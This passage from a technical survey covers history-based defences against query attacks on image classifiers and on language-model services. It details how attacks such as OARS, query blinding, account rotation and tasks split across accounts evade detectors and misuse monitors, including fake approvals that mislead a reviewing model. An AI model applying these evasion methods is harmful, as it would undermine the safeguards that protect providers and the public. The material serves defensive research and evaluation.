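*PIHA* (Choi, Shin and Choi, 2023) kept the shared store and the rejections but used a perceptual hash, a code designed to stay similar as long as the picture looks the same. PIHA blurs the picture slightly, keeps only the hue, adds up the values in blocks of 7 by 7 pixels, and records how each block compares with its neighbours. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) found that, on a collection of very small images, PIHA could detect more of the slightly altered pictures than Blacklight could, but that both did poorly on ImageNet when the alterations were larger.

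Hooda and colleagues also show why no threshold solves the problem of false alarms. Let d be the distance between two stored codes and τ the threshold for a match. Then

detection rate = P(d(x, x + δ) ≤ τ)

false-positive rate = P(d(x₁, x₂) ≤ τ),

where x + δ is an attacker's altered copy of x, and x₁ and x₂ are unrelated honest pictures. Raising τ catches more altered copies but also matches more honest pairs. Larger alterations make the trade-off worse.

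The false-positive rate in this formula is for a single pair of pictures, but a shared store compares each new picture with many others. Suppose two pictures from honest customers have a one in 100 million chance of matching, independently of other pairs. A new picture has about a 1% chance of matching something in a shared store of a million, but only a 0.001% chance in one customer's history of a thousand. A shared store therefore needs a much stricter test of similarity than a single customer's history.

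The table lists the main choices, drawing on a comparison in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023). It includes IIoT-SDA, a detector for malware classifiers in industrial equipment that combines separate histories with rejection.

| Detector | What it stores | Whose queries it compares | What counts as a match | What happens on a match |
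|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 256 numbers per picture | One account's | Small mean distance to the 50 nearest | Account banned |
| Blacklight | 50 hashes per picture | Everyone's | More than 25 hashes shared with one stored picture | Query rejected |
| PIHA | One perceptual hash per picture | Everyone's | Few differences from the nearest hash | Query rejected |
| IIoT-SDA | A neural network's encoding of each program file | One account's | Small distance to the 11 nearest | Query rejected |

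Banning accounts based on matches in a shared store would be risky, because two unrelated customers may upload the same popular photograph. Rejecting the query is much safer for them. But an attacker whose query is rejected learns immediately that the picture was too close to an earlier one, and loses only that query. Feng and colleagues used this information to build an attack. With the 2019 detector, an attacker has to lose an account to learn the same thing.

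## How attackers got round history-based detection on image classifiers

Testing a detector against standard attacks measures how well it catches people who don't know it is there. Adaptive attacks, designed with knowledge of the defence, are a harder test. In 2019, Chen and colleagues tried several on their own detector and could weaken it but not defeat it. Four years later, Feng and colleagues defeated that detector and three others. They beat three of the four by learning from rejected queries.

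### Query blinding

Chen and colleagues called their main method query blinding. The attacker wants the classifier's answer for a picture that the detector could flag because it resembles earlier queries. So the attacker sends a disguised version and uses the result to infer the answer for the original. The disguise has to change the picture enough to get past the detector without changing the classifier's answer.

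The researchers combined NES with eight image edits, such as rotating the picture or changing its brightness. They also trained a neural network called an auto-encoder to disguise pictures. The training rewarded it for making two disguises of the same picture very different from each other, and penalised it when a disguise changed a classifier's output. They used a separate classifier for this, trained on a tenth of the data, because a real attacker could not train against the target.

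The last column below is the number of queries divided by 51, the most detections that this detector could have made.

| Disguise used with NES | Success rate | Average queries | Average detections | Most possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 7% | 10,200 | 198 | 200 |
| Contrast | 23% | 11,200 | 219 | 220 |
| Brightness | 55% | 13,500 | 264 | 265 |
| Auto-encoder | 76% | 13,400 | 97 | 263 |

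Detections fell from 6,377 with undisguised NES to 264 because the researchers had also changed a setting so that NES sent far fewer queries. The three edits themselves hid almost nothing. Only the auto-encoder got many queries past the detector, which made 37% of the detections it could have made.

The average of 97 detections appears to cover only successful runs. If each failed run had used its full allowance of 200,000 queries and triggered detections at the same rate, the attacker would have lost about 550 accounts per success. An attacker who gave up sooner on failing runs would have lost many fewer accounts.

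### Waiting for the history to expire

Chen and colleagues also estimated how long an attacker with a single account would need to avoid detection completely. Suppose the service stores each query for 100 hours, and the attacker somehow knows which query will set off the detector. The attacker stops just before sending it, waits for the history to expire and then carries on. With the auto-encoder, that means 97 pauses:

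97 × 100 hours = 9,700 hours, or about 404 days.

If the service instead keeps only the last 10,000 queries, the attacker can push out the old ones by sending unrelated pictures. This would take about 970,000 queries and cost roughly $1,500 at the prices of the time, compared with $20 without a detector.

Both figures assume one account and the best attack the researchers had in 2019. Each account has its own history, so an attacker rotating among ten accounts would need about 40 days instead of 404. A more efficient attack would also need fewer pauses.

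### What a ban reveals

The 2019 detector's encoder was secret, but an attacker can submit 51 pictures and see whether the account is banned. This gives a yes-or-no answer, or one bit of information, about which pictures the detector encodes as similar. The attacker can learn more by continuing until the account is banned, because the timing of the ban is also informative. Chen and colleagues calculated that the most efficient version would reveal about 5.6 bits per account. They expected an attacker to need thousands of accounts to learn enough about the encoder this way.

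Delaying a ban can hide some of the information its timing reveals. Suppose the service closes accounts only when their query count reaches a power of two (64, 128, 256). In about a million queries there are at most 21 possible ban points, so the timing reveals no more than log₂ 21, or 4.4 bits. But an attacker detected just after the 64th query could continue until the 128th, and might need only half as many accounts. If each possible ban point is instead 10% higher than the one before, the attacker gets at most 10% more queries per account, which would reduce the 97 accounts to 88, but the timing could reveal up to 6.7 bits.

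Feng and colleagues realised that the attacker only needs to know how far apart two queries must be for the second to pass, and doesn't have to reconstruct the encoder. This distance is a single number, and every rejection or ban helps the attacker narrow it down.

### The 2023 attack

The method is called Oracle-guided Adaptive Rejection Sampling (OARS). In computer science, an oracle is anything that answers a particular kind of question on request. Here the oracle is the detector, and the question is whether a query is too similar to an earlier one.

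In the first stage of OARS, the attacker sends small batches of noisy copies of a picture, adding more noise if the service rejects too many and less if it accepts them, until they find roughly the least noise that gets through. Using the least noise keeps the gradient estimate as accurate as possible. In the second stage, the attacker runs an ordinary attack with that amount of noise and replaces any query the service rejects with a new random one. The attacker can use the same approach to set the size of the attack's steps towards its goal.

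Feng and colleagues tested this on the 2019 detector, Blacklight, PIHA and IIoT-SDA. They used six attacks: NES, the Boundary Attack, HSJA, QEBA, Square (which alters random squares of the picture) and SurFree (which searches in random directions). Each attack had 100 pictures and up to 100,000 queries per picture. The detectors stayed on throughout, including while the attacker was measuring them, and the attacks used no information about which detector was running.

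The table gives success rates against Blacklight on CIFAR-10. NES and Square had access to the classifier's confidence scores in these tests, so they needed far fewer queries than the label-only version of NES that Chen and colleagues used.

| Attack | Stops at first rejection | Replaces rejected queries | Also adjusts spacing | Average queries with both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 0% | 0% | 99% | 1,540 |
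| Square | 0% | 0% | 93% | 218 |
| HSJA | 0% | 0% | 82% | 1,615 |
| QEBA | 0% | 0% | 98% | 1,294 |
| SurFree | 0% | 79% | 81% | 145 |
| Boundary Attack | 0% | 7% | 98% | 3,302 |

The zeros in the first column come from a test that ended at Blacklight's first rejection. Nearly all of SurFree's improvement came from continuing after a rejection. The other five attacks needed to adjust their spacing. A repeat with 1,000 pictures gave similar results, including 96% for NES.

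For every combination of detector and dataset in the main tests, at least one attack succeeded 99% of the time or more. Some attacks did much worse. On ImageNet, the Boundary Attack got past Blacklight only 38% of the time, while HSJA succeeded half the time and needed about 27,600 queries when it did.

The researchers estimated that getting past a detector adds $1 to $18 to the cost of each adversarial example, assuming that online classifiers charge $1 to $1.50 per thousand queries. NES needed about 900 queries without Blacklight and 1,540 with it, and the roughly 640 extra queries would cost less than a dollar. The attacker also needs about 1,000 queries to choose suitable settings for each new dataset.

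These figures count a rejected query the same as any other. That is right for Blacklight, which leaves the account open, but would be wrong for a service that also closed accounts after repeated rejections. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which NES with OARS beat Blacklight on ImageNet after 3,075 queries. Blacklight rejected about 2.6% of them, or 80. If each rejection had closed an account, the attacker would have lost 80 accounts.

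### Fewer queries, fewer bans

Against the 2019 detector, Feng and colleagues ran the standard attacks without trying to avoid detection and switched to a new account after each ban. They had first found with a short test that the detector banned accounts and kept a separate history for each one. The test used about 50 queries and one account, which the figures below include.

All six attacks succeeded at least 98% of the time. On average, Square used two accounts, SurFree three, the Boundary Attack 14, NES 18, QEBA 19 and HSJA 21. These numbers are close to what the attacks would need if the detector banned an account every 51 queries, its maximum rate.

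Comparing these figures with the 97 accounts from 2019 overstates the improvement for some of the newer attacks. Square, SurFree and the Boundary Attack could produce any wrong label in these tests, whereas Chen and colleagues' attacks had to produce a particular one. HSJA is the closest match because it aimed for a chosen label without seeing confidence scores, although the limit on changes to the picture was different. With about 20 pauses instead of 97, the wait on a single account would fall from 404 days to 83.

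### The trade-off between detection and false alarms

A defender could respond to wider spacing by treating less similar pictures as matches, but that would also flag more honest customers. Hooda and colleagues proved a limit on how well a detector can catch attacks without flagging honest customers. They assume the attacker adds noise δ to a picture, with the change to each of its d colour values drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation β. They also assume the detector's encoder roughly preserves distance, so two pictures a distance D apart have encodings between K_L × D and K_U × D apart.

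Let τ be the threshold for a match, α the false-positive rate for a pair of honest pictures, and M the average distance between such pictures. The proof then has three steps:

1. The detector can catch a noisy copy only if its encoding is within τ of the original's. The size of the noise, ‖δ‖, must therefore be at most τ/K_L.
2. Any two honest pictures less than τ/K_U apart will also match. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can be far above its average, then implies that τ can be at most K_U × M/(1 − α).
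3. Putting the two together gives

detection rate ≤ P(‖δ‖ ≤ (K_U/K_L) × M/(1 − α)).

More noise lowers this ceiling, while accepting more false alarms raises it.

The theorem's upper limit on detection is very high, though. Noise with β = 0.05 moves a CIFAR-10 picture about 2.8 units (0.05 × √3,072). If unrelated pictures were 15 units apart on average, an illustrative figure, the theorem would allow a detector to catch nearly all of these queries with no false alarms. It rules out good detection only when the noise is at least about as large as the difference between unrelated pictures. Its assumption about distances is also hard to meet. The researchers acknowledge that Blacklight and PIHA don't satisfy it, and no neural encoder that compresses 3,072 values into 256 can satisfy it for every possible picture.

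The experiments are better evidence that the trade-off matters in practice. Hooda and colleagues found it when they tested Blacklight and PIHA on up to a million pictures. When Feng and colleagues raised Blacklight's similarity threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, the false positive rate rose from 0.2% to 0.9%, and every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time.

Hooda and colleagues found that noisier queries also gave the attacker gradient estimates that were less effective at pushing the classifier towards a mistake. A strict enough detector could therefore force the attacker to add so much noise that the queries became useless, but Feng and colleagues' results suggest that the detector would become a nuisance to honest users before it was that strict.

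### Attacks prepared on another model

A transfer attack avoids building up a query history. The attacker trains or obtains a different classifier for the same task, creates an adversarial example on it, and sends only the finished picture to the target. The detector then has no earlier queries from the attack to compare the picture with. The picture often fools the target too, because models trained for the same task tend to share weaknesses.

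The classifier itself has to provide the defence. Chen and colleagues tried ensemble adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from adversarial examples made using several other models. Their test favoured the attacker by providing a substitute model trained on the same data as the target.

| Pictures sent | Errors before the training | Errors after |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 7.8% | 14.6% |
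| Altered by a quick one-step method | 73.8% | 14.4% |
| Altered by a stronger method, any wrong label | 59.1% | 16.4% |
| Altered by a stronger method, chosen label | 18.8% | 1.0% |

After the training, altered pictures caused about as many errors as ordinary ones. But the error rate on ordinary pictures had nearly doubled, which made the classifier worse for honest customers. The Boundary Attack also still succeeded against the new classifier 95% of the time, with an average of 391 detections, so the training didn't replace the history-based detector.

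An attacker can also combine the two approaches. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues sent 8,192 queries, most of them spaced widely enough to avoid detection, and used the answers to train a small local copy of the classifier. They then built the adversarial example on the copy. The attack succeeded only 14% of the time and set off 82 detections, so it was no better overall than query blinding.

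### Countermeasures that failed

Feng and colleagues tried several ways to repair Blacklight. When they changed the size of its windows or the coarseness of its rounding, every attack still succeeded at least 80% of the time. When they replaced its fingerprints with each of two well-known image-matching codes in turn, NES still succeeded 99% and 96% of the time. Running Blacklight and PIHA together reduced the success rates to between 63% and 95%, but a customer would then face false alarms from both.

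They also considered answering suspicious queries with random labels, so that the attacker couldn't tell when the detector had found a match. But they argued that an attacker could recognise random answers by studying their distribution. Worse, an attacker might get an unaltered picture misclassified just by sending it twice, because the second label would be random.

### Newer detectors

To give the attacker less information, *AdvQDet* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) suggests answering a flagged query with the stored answer to the earlier, similar one. The attacker gets a plausible reply but learns nothing new from it. The detector uses an encoder trained to recognise altered versions of the same picture, and it detected seven standard attacks more than 99% of the time within five queries. The stored answer might still reveal the detector if it includes confidence scores, because two different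 pictures would rarely receive exactly the same scores. An honest customer who set off a false alarm could unknowingly get another picture's label.

Li, Zhang and colleagues look at whole sequences of queries instead. Their detector links each query to the most similar earlier one, then checks whether the group of linked queries resembles an attack. This can expose an attack even when each query is different enough to pass on its own. On average across their tests, OARS attacks succeeded 4% of the time against this detector, compared with 78% against Blacklight and 88% against PIHA. It also wrongly flagged 0.23% of frames from ordinary videos of faces, while Blacklight flagged 32%.

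The detector needs about 20 queries to recognise an attack, so it does worst against very short ones. On CIFAR-10, Square still succeeded 20% of the time and QEBA 18%, because on some pictures they finished within ten queries. OARS was designed to defeat a threshold on single queries, so an attack designed to hide the shape of a sequence would be a harder test for the detector.

The detector clears its history every 24 hours, so an attacker can wait for each reset before sending more queries. The researchers also calculate that, at 20.2 queries a day, an average attack of 6,721 queries would take 333 days. But that average includes some very slow attacks. SurFree needs about 167 queries on CIFAR-10, which would take just over eight days.

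Park, McLaughlin and Alouani (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, look for patterns in how an attacker updates one query to produce the next. The detector in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) can match queries less strictly because a second check, on the classifier's confidence scores (soft labels), removes many of the false alarms. This is a sensible response to the trade-off, since a detector with two independent kinds of evidence doesn't have to rely on one threshold.

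The 2026 test against OARS is less convincing. It covered only the similarity check and used 20 pictures from each dataset. No attack succeeded within 50,000 queries, but an attack with a true success rate of 10% would fail on all 20 pictures about one time in eight. On CIFAR-10, OARS also never beat ordinary Blacklight, although Feng and colleagues had reported success rates of 82% and 98% for the same two attacks, so the version of OARS in the newer test may have been weaker. The ImageNet results are more informative, because the attacks beat Blacklight 35% and 55% of the time but never beat the new check.

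The same researchers found that they could evade Blacklight more simply by changing a few scattered pixels in each query. This was enough to alter the query's fingerprint and took much less probing than OARS. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) also reports a randomised attack that evades Blacklight, in a test that counted any detection as a failure. Blacklight caught the competing attacks 95% to 100% of the time. An attacker who already knows how a detector compares queries may not need to learn much from its rejections.

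### What carries over to text

The lessons about testing apply beyond image classifiers. An evaluator of any history-based defence should keep it switched on, let the attacker continue after a rejection, and include attacks designed for that defence. The number of accounts an attack needs is a poor long-term measure of safety, because better attacks can need fewer accounts against the same detector. The text counterpart of a transfer attack is a finished jailbreak.

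Some direct evidence comes from text classifiers. *Proactive detection of query based adversarial scenarios in NLP systems* reports a history-based detector that caught more than 99.9% of several existing attacks. Blacklight had also achieved high detection rates against existing attacks before OARS. Feng and colleagues tested Blacklight on a classifier of film reviews and found that it cut the success rate of TextFooler, an attack that swaps words for synonyms, from 100% to zero. A rough version of OARS for text brought the success rate back up to 78%, but it changed 20% of the words on average, which may have altered the meaning of some reviews.

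OARS works well on pictures because an attacker can increase the noise in very small steps. More noise reliably makes two pictures less similar, and a small increase makes the classifier's answer only slightly less useful. With text, the number of edits is a much less reliable guide to whether a query will get past a detector or produce a useful answer, because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning and rewriting the whole sentence may preserve it.

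Some ways of disguising queries also need numerical scores. Chen and colleagues showed that an attacker can estimate a picture's score without querying it, by querying two points at different distances from it and extrapolating. If the score for "truck" is 0.40 at a distance of 1.0 and 0.39 at 1.1, the estimate for the original picture is 0.50. This defeated their own detector when the classifier returned confidence scores, but a chatbot's written refusal contains no comparable number.

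In other ways, text gives the attacker more freedom. An adversarial example has to stay close to one particular picture, but someone attempting a jailbreak can replace a failed prompt with a completely different one that asks for the same forbidden help. A detector that compares only the wording could miss the connection between the two prompts.

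## Detecting repeated jailbreak attempts in language-model traffic

To recognise a reworded prompt, a detector has to compare meanings. It usually does this with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network calculates from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The detector can then look for prompts with similar embeddings, much as the image detectors looked for similar images.

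An embedding mostly captures what a text is about and little of what its author wants. Someone planning a wedding may ask a chatbot about marquee hire, a seating plan and a playlist. These requests serve one purpose but have little in common as texts, while two strangers who want a wedding playlist will send nearly the same request. Similarly, one attacker's prompts can look unrelated, while prompts from different honest customers can look nearly identical.

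### Honest users also try again

People often rephrase their requests to chatbots, whereas an ordinary customer rarely uploads 50 nearly identical versions of one photograph. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort the user messages in WildChat-1M, a collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. Users tried again with a correction, clarification or other feedback in 26.5% of messages, and repeated the prompt without adding anything in another 4.8%. After the fifth turn of a conversation, 83% of messages were further attempts with feedback.

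Programmers also repeat their requests. Nam, Omran and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting LLMs for Code Editing*, studied a month of logs from a code-editing tool inside Google. When developers rejected a suggested edit, their next action was another request 24.3% of the time. About 7% of roughly 100,000 requests repeated the previous prompt word for word within ten minutes, and in rare cases a developer sent the same prompt up to 13 times.

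Matches with earlier traffic are also common. *Towards AI Search Paradigm* (2025) reports that about 31% of queries resemble an earlier one, while Blacklight matched only 0.37% of ordinary photographs. The two figures use different definitions of a match, but a text detector that treated every match as an attack would flag too many ordinary queries to be useful.

Retries after a refusal are better evidence of a jailbreak attempt than other retries, because refusals are rare and users mostly pushed back against poor answers. Refusals made up about 2.5% of responses in one collection of chats and under 1% in WildChat, according to *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025). In the first collection, many of the prompts that praised the model were jailbreak attempts in which the user was encouraging it to go further, so politeness is not evidence that a user is innocent.

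### What the provider is looking for

"Repeated attempts" can mean several things, and a detector built for one may miss the others.

| Target | Main evidence | History needed | Honest use that looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many flags on one account | Number and severity of flags | One account's flags, with or without the text | A business with thousands of users behind one account |
| Variants of one prompt on several accounts | Similar meaning, combined with suspicion | Text or embeddings from many accounts | A popular prompt that people copy from a website |
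| A harmful task split into harmless-looking parts | What the answers would achieve together | Text of all the requests that may belong together | A student or engineer working through a technical subject |

A counter is enough to detect the first target. The second needs a shared store, like Blacklight's, and some evidence that the prompt is harmful. The third is the hardest because the requests may contain nothing that a safeguard would flag.

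Anthropic dealt with a case of the third kind in 2025, when attackers used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations by giving it tasks that each looked innocent on their own. Anthropic identified the operation by connecting evidence from separate sessions, and banned the accounts involved.

### A test of one account's history

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested how well a provider could detect split tasks from a single user's history. Their attacker has a weak model without safeguards on a private computer, and access to a strong hosted model that refuses harmful requests. The attacker wants the strong model's help without being refused or flagged. The provider can store every request made under one stable account identifier, and can block the account once it has enough evidence.

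The researchers measure the attacker's gain, or uplift, on a set of tasks T as

Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T),

where r_attack is the share of tasks the attacker completes with the strong model's help and r_weak is the share the weak model completes alone. If the weak model can do the tasks, the attacker has no reason to risk an account. If the strong model answers them without objection, there is nothing for a detector to find. Two Claude models answered more than 99.9% of the questions in a leading misuse dataset, so it was no use for this test.

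The researchers therefore had GPT-4.1 write 4,800 new questions and then filtered them. They kept 4,042 on which several strong models agreed about the answer, then 1,227 that safety-trained Claude models refused, and finally 50 biology questions that weak models usually got wrong. They also produced 15 cybersecurity questions. They relied on agreement between models instead of checking the answers, so a few of the "correct" answers may be wrong.

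Splitting a task into parts is a larger threat to a well-defended model than ordinary jailbreaks are. GPT-5 correctly answered 1.3% of the biology questions when asked directly, because it refused nearly all of them. The best ordinary jailbreak raised this to 18.7%, and splitting the questions raised it to 50.6%. The questions are multiple choice with four options, so blind guessing would score about 25%.

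Harmful tasks split into parts are harder to detect than jailbreaks. Brown and colleagues report the AUC, which is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful item a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. When Meta's Llama Guard 3 judged each prompt alone, it scored 0.71 on jailbreaks and 0.60 on the parts of split tasks. After training on a fifth of the examples, it scored 0.89 and 0.76.

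The stateful monitor scores every prompt, keeps each user's 30 most suspicious, and gives that list to a language model, which labels the user harmful or benign. If the label is "harmful", the service denies the user's later requests. Keeping the most suspicious prompts works better than keeping the most recent, because ordinary prompts on a busy account would soon push an early suspicious one off a list of recent prompts.

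With histories of 10 to 400 queries, the AUC for split tasks rose from 0.71 to 0.86 when the larger model, Llama-3-70B, read the list, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 when the trained Llama Guard read it. The memory helped most when the model reading it could infer how the prompts were related.

Although the monitor's AUC was 0.86, only 13% to 19% of its flags were correct at the setting that caught 90% of harmful users. The paper labels the other 81% to 87% "FPR", which usually stands for false-positive rate, the share of honest users who are flagged. These figures are instead the share of flags that were wrong.

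The memory helped most when harmful prompts were rare. When they made up one in 1,000 of an attacker's prompts, 0.3% of the flags on single prompts were correct, compared with 14% for the monitor with a memory. At one in 4,000, the lowest rate tested, 17% of that monitor's flags were correct. This last result is hard to interpret because, if the histories in this test were also at most 400 queries long, about nine in ten of the longest would have contained no harmful prompt, and a monitor could have identified those users only by luck.

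The harmless prompts in these tests, however, were questions about the same sensitive subjects. Most real customers ask about something else, so a smaller share of them would set off the monitor.

The design depends on each person staying with one account. Brown and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that switching accounts costs money and may itself look suspicious.

A monitor also has to flag misuse in time, because a provider can close the account after a late flag but can't take back the answers. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested 17 monitor configurations on simulated conversations between users and AI agents. They gave credit only if the first flag came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the step that completed the attacker's goal. On tasks split into parts, the monitors that judged the agent's actions had an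 AUC of 0.95, but every monitor did poorly on timing. All the parts of each task were in one conversation, which is the easiest case for a monitor.

### Reading across accounts, step by step

A second team under the same lead author extended the search to many accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that runs while the service is answering requests. For each new request, it works as follows:

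1. **Score.** A small language model reads the request and the conversation so far, and gives them a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. **Embed.** A second model turns the conversation into an embedding.
3. **Assign to a cluster.** The monitor compares the embedding with the centre of each existing cluster, a group of conversations with similar content from any number of accounts. It adds the conversation to the closest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
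4. **Escalate.** If the request looks suspicious enough, or its cluster has collected enough suspicious material from other sessions, another language model reads the request alongside the most suspicious entries in the cluster. It then allows or refuses the request.

Clusters keep the search fast. If a million stored conversations fell into 5,000 clusters, the monitor would make 5,000 comparisons for each request instead of a million.

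The rule for escalating a cluster lets several weak signals add up. The monitor adds the k highest scores in the cluster and compares the total with a threshold. It also requires k earlier conversations to exceed a minimum score, so that one high score can't make up for low ones. Suppose k is three, the minimum is 0.4, and the threshold for the total is 1.6. Conversations from three accounts with scores of 0.60, 0.55 and 0.50 would add up to 1.65 and trigger a review, even if the service normally ignored any conversation scoring below 0.8.

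The reviewing model is prompted to give more weight to related steps in different sessions than to repetition within one. It is also prompted not to refuse a request just because the request mentions software vulnerabilities, and not to follow instructions in the conversations it reads.

### What the cross-account monitor caught

Brown and colleagues hid simulated cyberattacks, each spread over several accounts, among harmless coding and web-browsing conversations. They compared their monitor with a standard one that used the same small model, GPT-4.1 mini, to judge each conversation separately. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused at least one harmful request in it. The last column of the table is the share of harmless conversations in which the monitor refused something.

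| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Cross-account | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Cross-account | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Cross-account | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The last two rows are the most useful for a provider. When catching the same number of campaigns, the cross-account monitor interrupted fewer than half as many harmless conversations.

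It also caught attacks earlier. With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the figure for the slowest cases was 25.4 harmful steps, against 37.2 for a standard monitor that caught 68.3% of campaigns. This benefit partly overlaps with missing fewer campaigns, because the calculation counts each missed campaign at its full length. A monitor that misses fewer campaigns therefore gets a better time even if it is no quicker on the ones it catches.

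The extra delay was negligible for about 99% of requests, since most went through only the score and the cluster comparison. The few that the monitor escalated had to wait for the second model.

Brown and colleagues report that the cross-account monitor's advantage over the standard monitor persists but narrows as harmless traffic grows very large. In the table, catching around 85% of campaigns meant affecting about 3% of harmless conversations when there were ten for each harmful one, and 4.3% when there were a hundred. In one of the larger streams, with 272 harmful and 27,200 harmless conversations, 4.3% would be about 1,170 interrupted conversations. Real traffic probably contains far more than a hundred harmless conversations for each harmful one.

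These rates are also high for a commercial service. Cunningham and colleagues' classifier flagged only 0.05% of queries in real traffic. The rates here are per conversation, and a long conversation has more chances than a single query to set off a false alarm, but that is unlikely to fully explain such a wide gap. A newer model than GPT-4.1 mini might make fewer mistakes.

### Why it also caught ordinary jailbreaks

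Six testers then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor. They made more than 100,000 attempts in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user IDs, and could see the suspicion scores and cluster assignments as they worked.

The researchers found that related requests could end up in neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review, so the final version compares each request with a set of nearby clusters. They also found that ambiguous conversations could stay in a cluster's memory too long and cause false alarms, so they removed duplicates and showed the reviewing model only the most suspicious entries.

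The researchers built the monitor to detect split tasks and were surprised that it also helped against ordinary jailbreaks. The testers tended to reuse variants of a jailbreak from one session to the next, even under a new user ID, so the reviewing model received several versions together. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often when other sessions contained more related activity. A longer history within the same conversation helped at first, but the benefit soon levelled off.

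This is the most direct evidence that query histories can catch repeated jailbreak attempts on a language model. It exploits a weakness of Best-of-N and similar attacks, which is that they send many versions of one request. But the evidence comes from six people working on a shared set of tasks. Their prompts were probably more alike than those of unrelated attackers would be, although people who copy the same jailbreak from a website would also be easy to group. The reported result is a rising trend for ordinary jailbreaks rather than an overall detection rate, so evaluators can't use it to estimate how many attempts an attacker would get.

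The monitor did less well against prompts written to mislead the reviewing model, for example with fake approvals. It caught these in 528 of 644 sessions (82%). An image detector that compares hashes can't be misled this way because it doesn't process instructions.

### Detection without account data

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*, assume that the provider can't tell who sent any request. Their detector, also called TwinGate, stores two embeddings of every request in one shared history. The first captures the request's literal meaning. The second comes from a model they trained to place the parts of one harmful task close together, even when their subjects differ. The training also pushed these harmful groups away from harmless requests, but it didn't group the harmless requests together.

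When a request arrives, TwinGate first looks for an earlier one with almost the same literal meaning and copies the earlier decision if it finds one. It does this because repeated versions of a harmless question can cluster in the second embedding and look like parts of an attack. Copying decisions keeps them consistent but also repeats any early mistake. If there is no match, TwinGate blocks the request when its second embedding is close enough to that of any earlier request.

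TwinGate intercepted at least one part of more than 76% of harmful tasks, while blocking fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. The 2019 image detector averaged over 50 neighbours, but a split task may have only a few parts, so TwinGate acts on a single match. In a smaller test, this rule caught 77% of tasks, with the first interception at request 2.65 on average. When the researchers required three matches, TwinGate caught 51%, and the average first interception came at request 4.11.

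Blocking one part of a task doesn't always stop the attacker, who may manage with the rest. The false-positive rate also applies to each request, so a regular user's risk of being wrongly blocked at least once grows with use. At a rate of 0.2%, someone who sends 100 harmless requests has about an 18% chance of at least one wrong block, assuming the errors are independent. This may be tolerable if the user loses one answer, but a provider could not close accounts because of a single block.

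Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that better matching can't give a provider both strong protection and few wrong blocks without something more, such as a reliable way to link accounts or a cost for new identities.

### A hundred attackers among ten million accounts

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly wrong flags when attackers are rare. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, of which 100 belong to attackers. Its detector catches 90% of the attackers and wrongly flags 0.1% of the honest accounts. Then

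correct flags = 100 × 0.9 = 90

wrong flags = 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

share of flags that are correct = 90 / 10,090 ≈ 0.9%.

If the provider banned every flagged account, about 111 honest customers would lose access for each attacker it stopped.

On a benchmark with 100 attackers and 100 honest users, the same detector would catch 90 attackers and wrongly flag an honest user in about one of every ten runs, so about 99.9% of its flags would be correct. Pramod and colleagues avoid scores that depend on the ratio of attackers to honest users, because misuse is rare in real traffic but common in benchmarks. They report how much misuse a monitor catches while flagging fewer than 10% of harmless conversations. That is a reasonable way to compare monitors, but wrongly flagging 10% of accounts in the earlier example would affect a million people.

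A stricter threshold is unlikely to solve the problem. If the detector still caught 90 attackers, it could wrongly flag only about one honest account in 111,000 for half its bans to be correct. A test with 27,200 harmless conversations is too small to measure a rate that low.

A second review of the flagged accounts can do more. If the reviewer confirms 90% of the attackers that the detector flagged, the result depends on how many honest accounts the reviewer mistakes for attackers.

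| Stage | Attackers | Honest accounts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the detector | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| After a review that wrongly confirms 1% | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| After a review that wrongly confirms 20% | 81 | 2,000 | 4% |

The review prevents nine correct bans. In the better case it also prevents 9,900 wrong ones, but more than half of the remaining bans are still mistakes.

The 1% figure would be hard to achieve, because the honest customers the detector sends to the reviewer are the ones who look most like attackers, including professional jailbreak researchers. If the reviewer reads the same prompts and looks for the same signs, they will repeat many of the detector's mistakes. The reviewer needs different evidence, such as the rest of the account's history, the model's answers, or an explanation from the customer.

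At ten minutes each, reviewing 10,090 accounts would take about 1,680 hours, or 42 weeks for one person working full time. Quick automated checks therefore have to come before human review, the order OpenAI describes for its biology and cybersecurity reviews.

A false-positive rate for accounts also needs a time period. If the 0.1% applied to each month and the errors affected different accounts each time, the detector would wrongly flag about 120,000 accounts in a year.

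Published totals would not reveal ten thousand wrong bans, which would have been only 1.4% of the accounts Anthropic reported banning in the first half of 2025.

A milder response limits the damage. Like Blacklight, the 2026 monitor and TwinGate refuse single requests and leave the account open.

### The privacy cost of keeping histories

Each of these detectors requires the provider to store data about its customers, most of whom are honest. A flag counter needs the least data because it can work without storing any text.

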